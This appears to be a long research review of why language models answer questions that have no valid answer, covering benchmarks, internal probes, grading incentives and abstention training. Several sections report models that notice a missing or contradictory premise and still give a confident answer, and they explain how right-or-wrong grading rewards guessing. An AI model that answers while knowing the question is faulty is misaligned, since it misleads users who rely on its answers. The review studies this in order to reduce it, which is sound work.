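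The wording may also encourage an answer. "Which president's term ended exactly half a year before January 20, 2001?" implies that some president's term did, so a model may name the closest candidate. Allowing the model to reply "No answer" makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because models often give a substantive answer even when the instructions let them reject every candidate.

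Some of the questions are also faulty. Kim and colleagues compared 130 of GPT-4o's English questions with the original queries and found that 91.5% were accurate. In some cases, GPT-4o had changed a specific day to a whole month. Suppose the query is for a term that ended on November 1, but the question has "in November" instead. A term that ended on November 15 is then a correct answer, though the answer key still lists none. The most common kind of mistake was less serious, such as changing "prime minister of Japan" to "Japanese prime minister".

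The automatic marking made mistakes too. Compared with manual marking, it had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.90 on questions with no answer. Together, faulty questions and faulty marking could shift a model's score by several points or more, but they can't explain why Mixtral failed on 92% of the questions with no answer.

#### Testing the effect of a matching date

An experiment could test the effect of the match by varying whether the date in the question appears in the table, while keeping "none" as the correct answer. The table could list every president's term in an invented country, and the question would always ask whose term ended exactly half a year before January 20, 2001. The two versions of the table would differ only in the date of one handover between presidents, which would be January 20, 2001 in one version and a different date in the other.

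| Version | Term ended | Printed date in a row? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | January 20, 2001 | Yes | None |
| No match | February 3, 2001 | No | None |
| Answerable | July 20, 2000 | No | That president |

The wording and the arithmetic are the same in all three versions. In the first two, the same person is in office on July 20, 2000, so a model that looks up who was president that day makes the same mistake in both. The false-answer rate should be higher in the first version than in the second if the matching date misleads models, and about the same in both if the wording or the arithmetic is the problem. The answerable version shows whether a model answers "none" every time.

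A higher rate in the first version could mean that the model matched the date alone, or that it skipped the phrase "half a year before" and correctly answered the simpler question of whose term ended on January 20, 2001. A fourth version could distinguish these explanations by putting January 20, 2001 in an irrelevant column, such as the day someone last edited the row. A model that still chose that row more often would be responding to the match itself. The experiment would need many tables with different dates, because a single example could be easy or hard for unrelated reasons.

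### Knowing the facts but choosing the wrong answer

The invented records raise the possibility that familiar associations interfere with the constraint. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied such interference in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using a benchmark called TrapQA. Its larger part has 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits two similar scientists and a final fact that rules one out. In a simple example, the model has to choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the important modern physicist who did *not* develop special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity may lead a model to choose Einstein.

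Hu and colleagues checked whether wrong choices came from missing knowledge by asking the model about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. They also repeated the test with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. The table's middle column covers only the items for which the model answered both separate questions correctly.

| Model | Errors, names only | Errors, names only, both facts known | Errors, profiles supplied |
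|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |

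Models sometimes failed to use facts they could state when asked directly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low reasoning, 61% of the errors were of this kind. Some correct answers to the direct questions may have been guesses, so this measure may slightly overstate what the models knew. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the other models' rates.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often associations occur in the training data. Their formal model compares a shortcut, such as relativity and Einstein, with the association that leads to the right answer. If π is the frequency of each association in training, then approximately

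P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≥ π(shortcut) / π(right)

When the shortcut is more frequent, the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. But the derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two associations, so the deciding fact has no influence. The formula describes what a model would do if it ignored the constraint, without explaining why it would ignore it.

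The results also rule out the simple version of the explanation, that models choose the more famous name. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning erred on 8.2% of questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one and on 13.5% of the others. All eight model settings showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues conclude that the relevant associations are more specific, such as those between a person and a prize. They couldn't measure how often these associations occur in the training data, because the companies don't publish it.

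#### Everyday decisions

The second part of TrapQA states the constraint in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall it. Its 500 questions are based on puzzles such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. In one question, the payroll office needs only a copy of a receipt, while the toll agency needs the original for a refund. One model chose the original when asked what to submit to payroll.

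Gemini made errors on 3.6% of these questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. The questions are more like TDBench's, because the prompt contains everything needed for the answer and a familiar cue suggests a different one.

Neither part of TrapQA shows why a model answered "Clinton". One of the two options is always right, so a model never has to reject both. On the scientist questions, supplying the profiles removed nearly all of the errors, whereas models in TDBench often failed even when the prompt included the table rows. These results don't conflict, because the models in TrapQA are newer and comparing two profiles is easier than doing date arithmetic on a table. But failing to recall facts at the right moment is a poor explanation for errors when the prompt already contains those facts.

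### How a word in the prompt becomes more likely

A more basic effect could also favour names from the supplied text. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, measured how the words in a prompt change the probability that a model will write them next. One of their questions asks what colour mangoes are on the inside. Before it, they put one of four kinds of text:

- a related fact, such as bananas being white on the inside
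- an unrelated fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada
- a single random word, such as "Promotion"
- a false statement, such as bananas being green on the inside

All four made the model more likely to answer with the word from the added text ("white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green"). Niu and colleagues call this *contextual entrainment* and found it in all five models they tested, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Even a random word became more likely, so the effect doesn't depend on the word being relevant. But meaning still matters, since false statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

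The added text often made the word 10 to 100 times more likely, but without that text the word typically had a probability of only 0.00001 to 0.001. Even a 100-fold increase from 0.001 gives only 0.1, which is usually too low to displace a correct answer to which the model assigns a high probability.

#### Switching off attention heads

Niu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produce the effect. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 *attention heads*, the separate units that make up its attention. They used an automatic search to find a small set of heads whose removal would most weaken the effect. For questions about capital cities, the search found 36.

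In one test, the prompt falsely said that Moscow was the capital of Germany and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the possible next words. With the 36 heads switched off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. Across all the test questions about capitals, the distracting word had an average rank of 1,757 without the misleading text and 38 with it. Switching off the heads changed the average to 1,290.

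This is stronger evidence about causes than TDBench provides, because the researchers changed one part of the model and observed the result. They searched for the heads using different questions from those in the final test, and switching the heads off had only a small effect on tasks such as arithmetic and translation. But each type of fact involved a different set of 30 to 110 heads, so there is no reason to expect the heads for capital cities to control answers about dates.

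The correct capital also had an average rank of 1.00 in every condition, so it was always the most likely next word. On these questions, contextual entrainment made the wrong answer more likely relative to the correct one but didn't change the model's top answer. It could still change the top answer on a question where the two were closer in probability to begin with.

The effect doesn't explain the Clinton example from TDBench. The prompt contains the names of many presidents and, in its instructions, the phrase "No answer", so the effect should make all of these more likely, not just Clinton. It could explain the reply only if it were stronger for a name in the same row as the printed date, which Niu and colleagues didn't test. Researchers could check this by running the experiment with the invented country on a small open model. They would find the heads that matter for dates, then see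 whether switching them off reduces the difference between the versions with and without a matching date.

### Changing one constraint at a time

A solver that applies constraints should also change its answers when a constraint changes. *RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2023) groups questions that share some constraints. In one group, the questions ask for pianists born in Paris, pianists born in Paris who play Western classical music, and Western classical pianists *not* born in Paris. Matching the words "Paris" and "pianist" would return the same people for all three questions, but no correct answer to the second is correct for the third.

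In the main version of the test, the model had to pick the right names from 100 candidates. Zhong and colleagues calculated the average F1 over all questions and the average of the lowest score in each group.

| Method | Average F1 | Average of the lowest F1 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Select all 100 candidates | 33.5% | 12.8% |
| Trained model with retrieved text | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| Trained model with the exact evidence | 95.0% | 83.4% |

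The trained model's 25.9-point drop, from 63.8% to 37.9%, can't all come from a failure to respond to changed constraints, although Zhong and colleagues interpret it as a lack of robustness to those changes. The lowest of several scores can't be higher than their average, and the two can differ widely for other reasons. In the first row, selecting all 100 candidates doesn't involve reading the question, yet the score still falls by 20.7 points. This happens because the questions in a group have different numbers of correct answers, and selecting every candidate does worst when few are right.

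The last row is better evidence, because the drop is only 11.6 points when the model is given sentences that support each part of the question. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding the right evidence and recognizing what it supports, although supplying the exact evidence also removes part of the reasoning. All the models are old, and the trained one is far smaller than a current LLM.

A more direct measure would compare the answers themselves. If a model lists a pianist under both "born in Paris" and "not born in Paris", it has failed to apply the constraint in at least one of the questions. Counting such contradictions wouldn't require a complete answer key, and it would avoid the problem with taking the lowest score. RoMQA's published scores don't include this count.

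### Competing records in long texts

The rows of a table all have the same form, which may make the right one harder to find. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in total, and asked for a value from one of them. They kept the length the same and changed only what the other records looked like.

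| Other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 100% | 100% |
| Same subject, different property | 100% | 100% |
| Same format, different names | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Names that share a surname with the right one | 100% | 98.3% |

Records with the same format caused more errors than records with similar names, which suggests that a record's layout can be a cue, as its words can. But only Claude Sonnet 4's drop of 11.1 points was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 22.2 points. A third model, Gemma 3 12B, followed the same pattern, but the service that ran it rejected 96% of requests, so its results are unreliable.

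Ghaffari and colleagues explain such errors as a competition in which the highest-scoring record wins. Suppose each wrong record has a probability *q* of scoring below a fixed threshold set by the right one, independently of the others. With *N* wrong records, the right one wins with a probability of at most

qᴺ

If *q* is 0.999, this is 74% for 300 records and 37% for 1,000. A model has to give the right record a larger lead to keep its accuracy on longer texts. In their model, the necessary lead grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *N*.

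Their own test of this prediction is weak. GPT-4o had to find a fact in a passage that also contained several similar decoy sentences with wrong values. It was right in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten with 300, 500 and 1,000. Accuracy should have kept falling if every extra sentence competed with the right one, but most of the added text was ordinary prose from a novel. Both errors at each of the longer lengths were values from the decoys, so GPT-4o had confused similar sentences rather than inventing an answer. The researchers did not observe its attention.

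When no record fits the question, there is no correct record to outscore the others, so the model has to reject even the highest-scoring one, as the checker did with the prime numbers.

#### Finding a constraint without applying it

Finding the relevant text doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. He, Villavicencio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MWE-ECL* with expressions that have a usual and a less usual meaning. "Riley spilled the beans" normally means that Riley revealed a secret. If the document begins by describing a warehouse full of dried beans, the sentence means that some beans fell on the floor. They put up to 128,000 tokens of neutral text between the description and the sentence, then asked eight recent models which meaning was right.

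Each model also answered two control questions. One asked what the opening had described, to check that the model could still find it. The other left out the opening, to show which meaning the model chose by default. The cases where the default was wrong matter most, because the model had to change its answer only in those cases.

In those cases, the models identified the opening correctly 98.9–100% of the time and chose the right meaning 80.6–100% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest gap between the two, scoring 98.9% on the opening and 80.6% on the meaning. When it had to answer both questions in a single reply, it identified the opening every time but chose the right meaning only 90–92% of the time. The two other models that took this combined test had a smaller gap or none.

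The result separates access to a constraint from its use more clearly than TDBench does, and with newer models. It may still understate what the models can do, because they had to answer with a single letter and five of the eight, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran with extended reasoning switched off. The competing cue was also the usual meaning of a phrase, which a model learns in training, rather than a date that appears in both the question and the text. As in TrapQA, one of the two options was always right. Replacing the right meaning with a third, equally wrong one would show whether models that can report the opening also use it to reject every option.

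## Why models answer when nothing fits

When DeepSeek V4 Pro misread "spilled the beans", it could usually still report that the document had opened with a warehouse full of beans. A model that answers a question with no valid answer may likewise have the evidence against its answer available, or it may never have worked out that nothing fits.

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents per minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't give the initial rate. A model that replies with a price may have overlooked the missing rate, which is a failure of *detection*. Or it may have noticed and assumed a rate, which is a failure of *disposition*, the model's tendency to answer or decline given what it has detected. Better reading or reasoning would fix the first failure, but fixing the second requires changing when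 the model answers.

The price alone doesn't show which failure occurred, but other evidence can. The *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes before its answer, may include a remark that the rate is missing. A probe can test whether the model's internal state differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. Researchers can also ask the same model, in a separate prompt, to check the question without solving it. If the model finds the fault when told to check, it may not have checked while solving the problem.

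### Faults that models mention and then ignore

Li and Gu examined Qwen3-4B's reasoning traces on 404 unanswerable questions. A judge program read only the question and the trace, and recorded whether the trace explicitly identified a missing premise, an ambiguity or an inconsistency. Hesitation alone didn't count. Almost four in five traces identified a fault in the question, but the model still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases.

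The model therefore identified a fault and answered anyway on about a third of the questions (0.8 × 42.7%). It failed on 53% of them, so these failures of disposition make up more than half of its failures. The others include replies that never mentioned the fault and replies in which the model never finished reasoning.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Some models invented the missing details. Others kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes repeating that information seemed to be missing.

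The researchers then interrupted the failed traces at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that had run to the limit, the model correctly abstained at one of these points, though a long trace gave it many chances to do so. It could also often explain why the problem was unanswerable, but the request for an explanation revealed that the problem had no answer. Li and Gu's audit is stronger evidence because their model identified the faults without such a hint.

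Detection can also be a matter of degree. In the study by Liu and colleagues, models were less confident in "I don't know" at the stopping points when they later failed than when they later abstained correctly. A model that writes in its trace that the problem may lack information, and then tries another interpretation, hasn't concluded that it does. Some apparent failures of disposition may therefore reflect weak detection.

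### Signals inside the model

A probe can find a signal that never appears in a model's written reasoning. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* tests this with math and code problems that have no valid result, such as cot(−540°), which is undefined. These problems are similar to questions with no correct answer.

The method finds the direction between the model's average internal state on answerable prompts and its average state on impossible ones, after removing the main ways in which answerable prompts differ from each other. Each new prompt is then scored by how closely its state points in that direction. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the average AUC was 0.939, meaning that a randomly chosen impossible prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen answerable one about 94% of the time.

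The direction was almost perpendicular to the one that governs refusals of harmful requests, with an average cosine of 0.087, where 1 would mean that they were identical. This may explain why the signal doesn't make a model decline, since the part of the model that learned to refuse harmful requests responds to a different direction.

The new prompts came from the same categories as those used to find the direction, so the score may partly reflect features that both sets share, such as a negative number under a square root. Interventions provide better evidence that the signal affects the model's behavior. Adding the direction to Mistral 7B's internal state at the strongest setting made it treat 35.4% of answerable code prompts as invalid, while random directions had almost no effect.

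Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured a model's preference just before it wrote its first token. They compared the highest score of any token that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure", with the highest score of any other token:

Δ = z(best answering token) − z(best abstaining token)

A model leans towards answering if Δ is positive and towards abstaining if Δ is negative. In tests of ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The tests used three sets of questions, which included questions with missing information and questions with no definitive answer.

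The average AUC was 0.811, so Δ usually distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions. But Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. Their description fits only part of the result, because the models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions. A different cutoff would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

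The models contained more information than Δ reflected. The researchers trained a small classifier on the contributions of individual components, and it decided correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ. It also lowered the false-abstention rate from 32.0% to 12.7%. Its remaining errors could come from faults that the models never detected.

#### Early answers and late corrections

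To find the components that matter most, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and MLP an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to make Δ higher on answerable questions and lower on unanswerable ones, while pushing every gate either open or closed. The components whose gates resisted this push made up a median of 5.2% of the model.

Components that promoted answering were generally in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention. On unanswerable questions that a model answered anyway, the preference for answering kept growing until about 90% of the way through the layers. The researchers conclude that the correction toward abstention often comes too late and is too weak.

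Strengthening the abstaining components up to threefold reduced the false-answer rate from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the false-abstention rate from 32.0% to 41.5%. Surprisingly, removing the components that supposedly promoted answering mostly turned abstentions into answers. Those components also help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so it is too simple to say that one group promotes answering and another opposes it.

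### Solving a tax case and checking it

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested whether models can use a separate check to find faults that they miss while solving. They made two kinds of faulty case from 91 tax cases. In 78, they removed a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income. In 108, they added a statement that contradicted another, for example that a couple files jointly when the case also says they file separately. Such a contradiction is a form of missing information, since one more fact would establish which statement is right.

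Each model had to return the tax due, or a null value if the facts didn't determine it. In a separate call, the same model had to label the same case as sound, missing a fact or contradictory. If it chose "contradictory", a program replaced its tax figure with an abstention.

| Model | Abstained, missing fact | Abstained, contradiction | Abstained, contradiction, with check | Accuracy lost on sound cases |
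|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 43.2% | 78.4% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.4% | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.5% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.8% | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0.0 points |

When they weren't asked to check the case, the four models that were accurate on sound cases usually ignored the contradiction. On 63–76% of the contradictory cases, they returned a tax figure within 10% of the figure for the original case. GPT-5 mini calculated a tax of $6,621 for a couple described as filing both jointly and separately. When asked to check the same case, it pointed out the conflict.

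GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy on the sound cases, but they had few correct answers to lose. They answered without reasoning and were right on only 29.7% and 17.9% of those cases. The other models' losses of up to 5.1 points are more informative.

Solving the case again doesn't seem to be a good substitute for the check. For the four accurate models, abstaining whenever three solutions disagreed would have caught 11–35% of the contradictions, compared with 75–83% for the check. But most of the models ran with settings that made their answers nearly identical each time, so more varied attempts might have caught more.

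The check also can't judge in general whether a case is answerable. On average, the models labelled 80% of the sound cases as missing a fact, often because the description omitted details such as age or itemized deductions. If the check had rejected cases with that label as well as those labelled contradictory, it would have rejected most of the sound ones. It worked because models rarely called a sound case contradictory.

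The models had to output a single number or null, so the researchers couldn't see any reasoning. A model may have detected the contradiction while calculating the tax and chosen one of the two statements, or it may never have compared them. In the second case, the model could have detected the fault but didn't check for it, which doesn't fully fit either explanation. A prompt to solve a problem may not lead a model to check whether the problem makes sense.

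### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

A model may also answer because answering usually earns more credit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. On such tests, any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

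*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5 mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini.

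Kalai and colleagues also tested how scoring affects a method for reducing errors. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the answers were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers but also accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. When the prompt described a scoring rule equivalent to losing 1 point for each wrong answer, the same method improved every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

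But describing the stakes wasn't enough to make the models cautious. Without the method, all four models had negative average scores under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. This agrees with the earlier finding that models often ignore the guessing threshold a penalty implies.

The argument explains why developers might select models that guess, since they choose training methods and data partly by benchmark scores, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing comes from that selection. It also assumes that an abstention scores zero, which isn't true when "none" is the recorded answer. Suppose a solver gives probability *q* to "nothing fits" and *p* to its best candidate. If the answer key can include "none", right-or-wrong grading favours answering "none" whenever *q* is greater than *p*. On a test where "none"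 is never the recorded answer, that reply scores zero even when it is true.

#### Errors that begin before the grading

Kalai and colleagues have a different explanation for errors that arise during *pretraining*, when a model learns to predict text. They compare producing a valid statement with the easier task of classifying statements as valid or invalid. Under their assumptions, a model's error rate when producing statements satisfies

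error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and invalid statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those in the training data. This mismatch should be small after pretraining. If a model can't distinguish valid from invalid statements, it will produce invalid ones, even when every training text is true.

Birthdays are a clear example because no pattern lets a model work one out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. But the explanation doesn't cover the payphone problem well, because nobody needs to remember an obscure fact to see that the initial rate is missing.

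### Training on problems that have answers

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark has six categories, which cover missing information, false premises, and questions with unknown, subjective, outdated or unclear answers. It has no category for empty answers.

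The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. It ranged from near zero on a set of medical questions to nearly 100% on a set of questions about unknown facts. Among Llama models, increasing size from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had the highest averages.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models with versions trained to reason and found that this training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented missing details and gave a definite answer despite uncertainty in their reasoning traces. Allowing more tokens for reasoning generally improved accuracy on reasoning tasks but reduced abstention further.

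The figure of 24% comes from only two pairs of models, s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also tested versions of the open model Tülu 3 saved after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check, reduced abstention.

Reinforcement learning makes replies that earn a reward more likely. If every problem has an answer and only that answer earns a reward, "I don't know" never earns one. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* points out that even a very unlikely guess is then better than a safe refusal. The results for Tülu 3 fit this explanation, though reinforcement learning may also have had other effects that contributed to them.

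#### Newer reasoning models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3.1 32B. The questions came from AbstentionBench and from a set of school mathematics problems with one necessary value removed. Every reasoning model was better at answering solvable questions than at abstaining on unanswerable ones. In four of the six model families, the ordinary version was better at abstaining than the reasoning version.

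The researchers attribute this difference to reasoning training. But part of the wider gap could come from better answers to solvable questions rather than worse abstention. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the AbstentionBench finding than for its size.

The traces suggest that the models often identified the missing information early. In an analysis by Tsvilodub and colleagues, identifying it required no more than about the first quarter of a trace. Yet the traces tended to be longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. In a small study, 83 people spent about the same time on both kinds. They usually recognized when a question had no definite answer, though they were better at recognizing answerable questions.

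Reasoning seemed to help when "none of the above" replaced the right option. In those questions, a model could calculate an answer and compare it with the list. When a premise is missing, the model has nothing definite to calculate, and a longer reasoning trace gives it more chances to invent the premise. The benefit of reasoning may therefore depend on whether more work can show that nothing fits.

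### Teaching a model to decline

If many models already detect the fault, a small amount of training might be enough to change what they do. Li and Gu trained Qwen3 models on the payphone problem alone, in ten rounds:

1. The model wrote 32 replies to the problem without any special instruction.
2. A frozen copy of the model received the problem with an instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain. It then gave its own probabilities for each next token in those replies.
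3. An update moved the trained model's probabilities closer to the copy's.

The training loss was the average difference between the two sets of probabilities:

L = E[(1/T) Σₜ KL(Pₜ(trained model) ‖ Pₜ(copy with instruction))]

Here *T* is the length of a reply in tokens, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The method needs no answer key and no label marking the problem as unanswerable. Li and Gu tested the result on 744 other questions from mathematics, history and science.

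| Model | Correct, unanswerable | Correct, answerable | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction only | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction only | 78.7% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 85.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% |

For Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone produced most of the improvement and hardly affected results on answerable questions. It contained no facts about any question, so it must have changed what the model looked for or how readily it abstained. Training added about 11 points on unanswerable questions but lowered the score on answerable ones by about 3.

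The training also reduced how often the model ignored a fault it had mentioned, from 42.7% to 4.5%. A probe of the model's internal state distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after training, with average AUCs of 0.957 and 0.955. This is the clearest evidence that disposition was the main problem for Qwen3-4B on such questions, because its behaviour changed greatly while the internal signal barely changed.

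As a control, Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained the model on the solvable version of the payphone problem. The model then scored 45.8% on unanswerable questions, no better than before. The effect therefore came from the missing rate, not from practice with payphone problems.

The harm to performance on answerable questions depends on the training example. Four other unanswerable problems also worked, but with them accuracy on answerable questions fell to between 80.3% and 88.2%, and the false-abstention rate was 2.9–6.8%. The payphone problem gave better overall results than any of these, so another example may lower accuracy and raise false abstentions more than the table shows. Two further problems had almost no effect.

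#### Acting on the signal during reasoning

Liu and colleagues encouraged abstention without changing the model's weights. Their method monitors the model's internal state as it reasons and intervenes when a probe indicates that the question is unanswerable. On their main set of mathematics problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 21.1% to 73.9%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 69.7% to 67.3%. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, and its accuracy on answerable problems fell by 1.5 points.

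Some of the additional abstentions came without a correct explanation. After the intervention, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B correctly explained only 61.9% of the unanswerable problems, 12 points below its abstention rate. Abstentions without a correct explanation would give little help to a user who needs to supply the missing fact.

Tsvilodub and colleagues instead trained models to stop reasoning sooner. They rewarded correct outcomes and penalized reasoning that continued after it was clear from the trace whether necessary information was missing. Across four models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, this improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the traces by 44%. The researchers report that the models kept their ability to answer solvable questions. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar material.

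#### A stated reward for abstaining

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* describes a more direct approach. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns *c* and a wrong answer earns 0, with *c* between 0 and 1. In principle, this teaches a model to abstain when its chance of answering correctly is below *c*.

In practice, ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward can produce a model that always abstains. Abstaining is easy to learn, and once a model does it almost every time, it has so few successful attempts to learn from that the updates become too small to change its behaviour. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, the program stopped trying to reach the goal whenever that square was worth 0.3 or more. When the square was worth 0.1, the program eventually ignored it.

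The proposed method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

As the probability of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training still strongly pushes the model to solve the problem even when it abstains nearly every time. The researchers train one model with several values of *c* and add an instruction to the prompt for each, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" when *c* is 0.8.

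On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. Since the original success rate was at most 20.9%, the model lost at least one in seven of its successes. That may still be worthwhile when errors do serious harm. But every AIME problem has an answer, so the test measures whether a model declines problems beyond its ability, not whether it can recognize that a question has no correct answer.

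Training on one kind of question may also have limited effects on others. Zhou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to abstain on questions about time, and Sadowski and Chudziak describe the effect on unfamiliar kinds of questions as limited. Li and Gu found broader transfer. Training Qwen3-4B on the payphone problem nearly tripled its abstention rate on unanswerable science questions, to 72.5%. Those questions came from AbstentionBench, whose builders had deleted the necessary context, so they had the same kind of fault as the payphone problem but in a new subject. A question like the one about Clinton's term would be a harder test, because the model would have to work out from complete information that the answer is "none".

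## Scoring and checking a test with answer sets of any size

Recall is undefined for the question about Clinton's term, which has no right answer, and precision is undefined whenever a model returns nothing. A test that mixes empty answers, single answers and lists needs a scoring rule that covers all three and an answer key that records every right answer.

### Scores for sets

For a returned set R and an answer set A, F1 works out to

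F1 = 2|R ∩ A| / (|R| + |A|)

A similar measure, *Jaccard overlap*, divides the number of shared answers by the number of different answers in the two sets together:

J = |R ∩ A| / |R ∪ A|

If the right answers are 29 and 31 and the model returns 29 and 33, F1 is 2/4, or 0.50, and the Jaccard overlap (J) is 1/3. The two measures always rank replies to the same question in the same order, because J = F1 / (2 − F1). However, their averages over many questions can rank two models differently.

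When only one of the sets is empty, both formulas give 0. When both sets are empty, the formulas give 0/0, and the usual convention is to score the reply as 1 because the model returned exactly the answer set. A program that treated 0/0 as 0 would mark every correct "none" as wrong.

The convention should apply only when the model explicitly answers "none". If a blank or cut-off reply counts as an empty set, a model that produces no output gets full marks on every question without an answer. "I can't tell" needs its own label for the same reason.

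### Three simple strategies

Suppose a test has three items, each asking which of five numbers are prime:

- 21, 27, 33, 35, 39 (none)
- 21, 27, 29, 33, 39 (only 29)
- 21, 29, 31, 33, 37 (29, 31 and 37)

One model always picks a single option, which is correct whenever the item has a correct option. A second always answers "none", and a third selects every option. The middle columns show F1 for each item.

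| Strategy | No answer | One answer | Three answers | Mean F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one option | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1/3 |
| Always say "none" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1/3 |
| Select everything | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0 |

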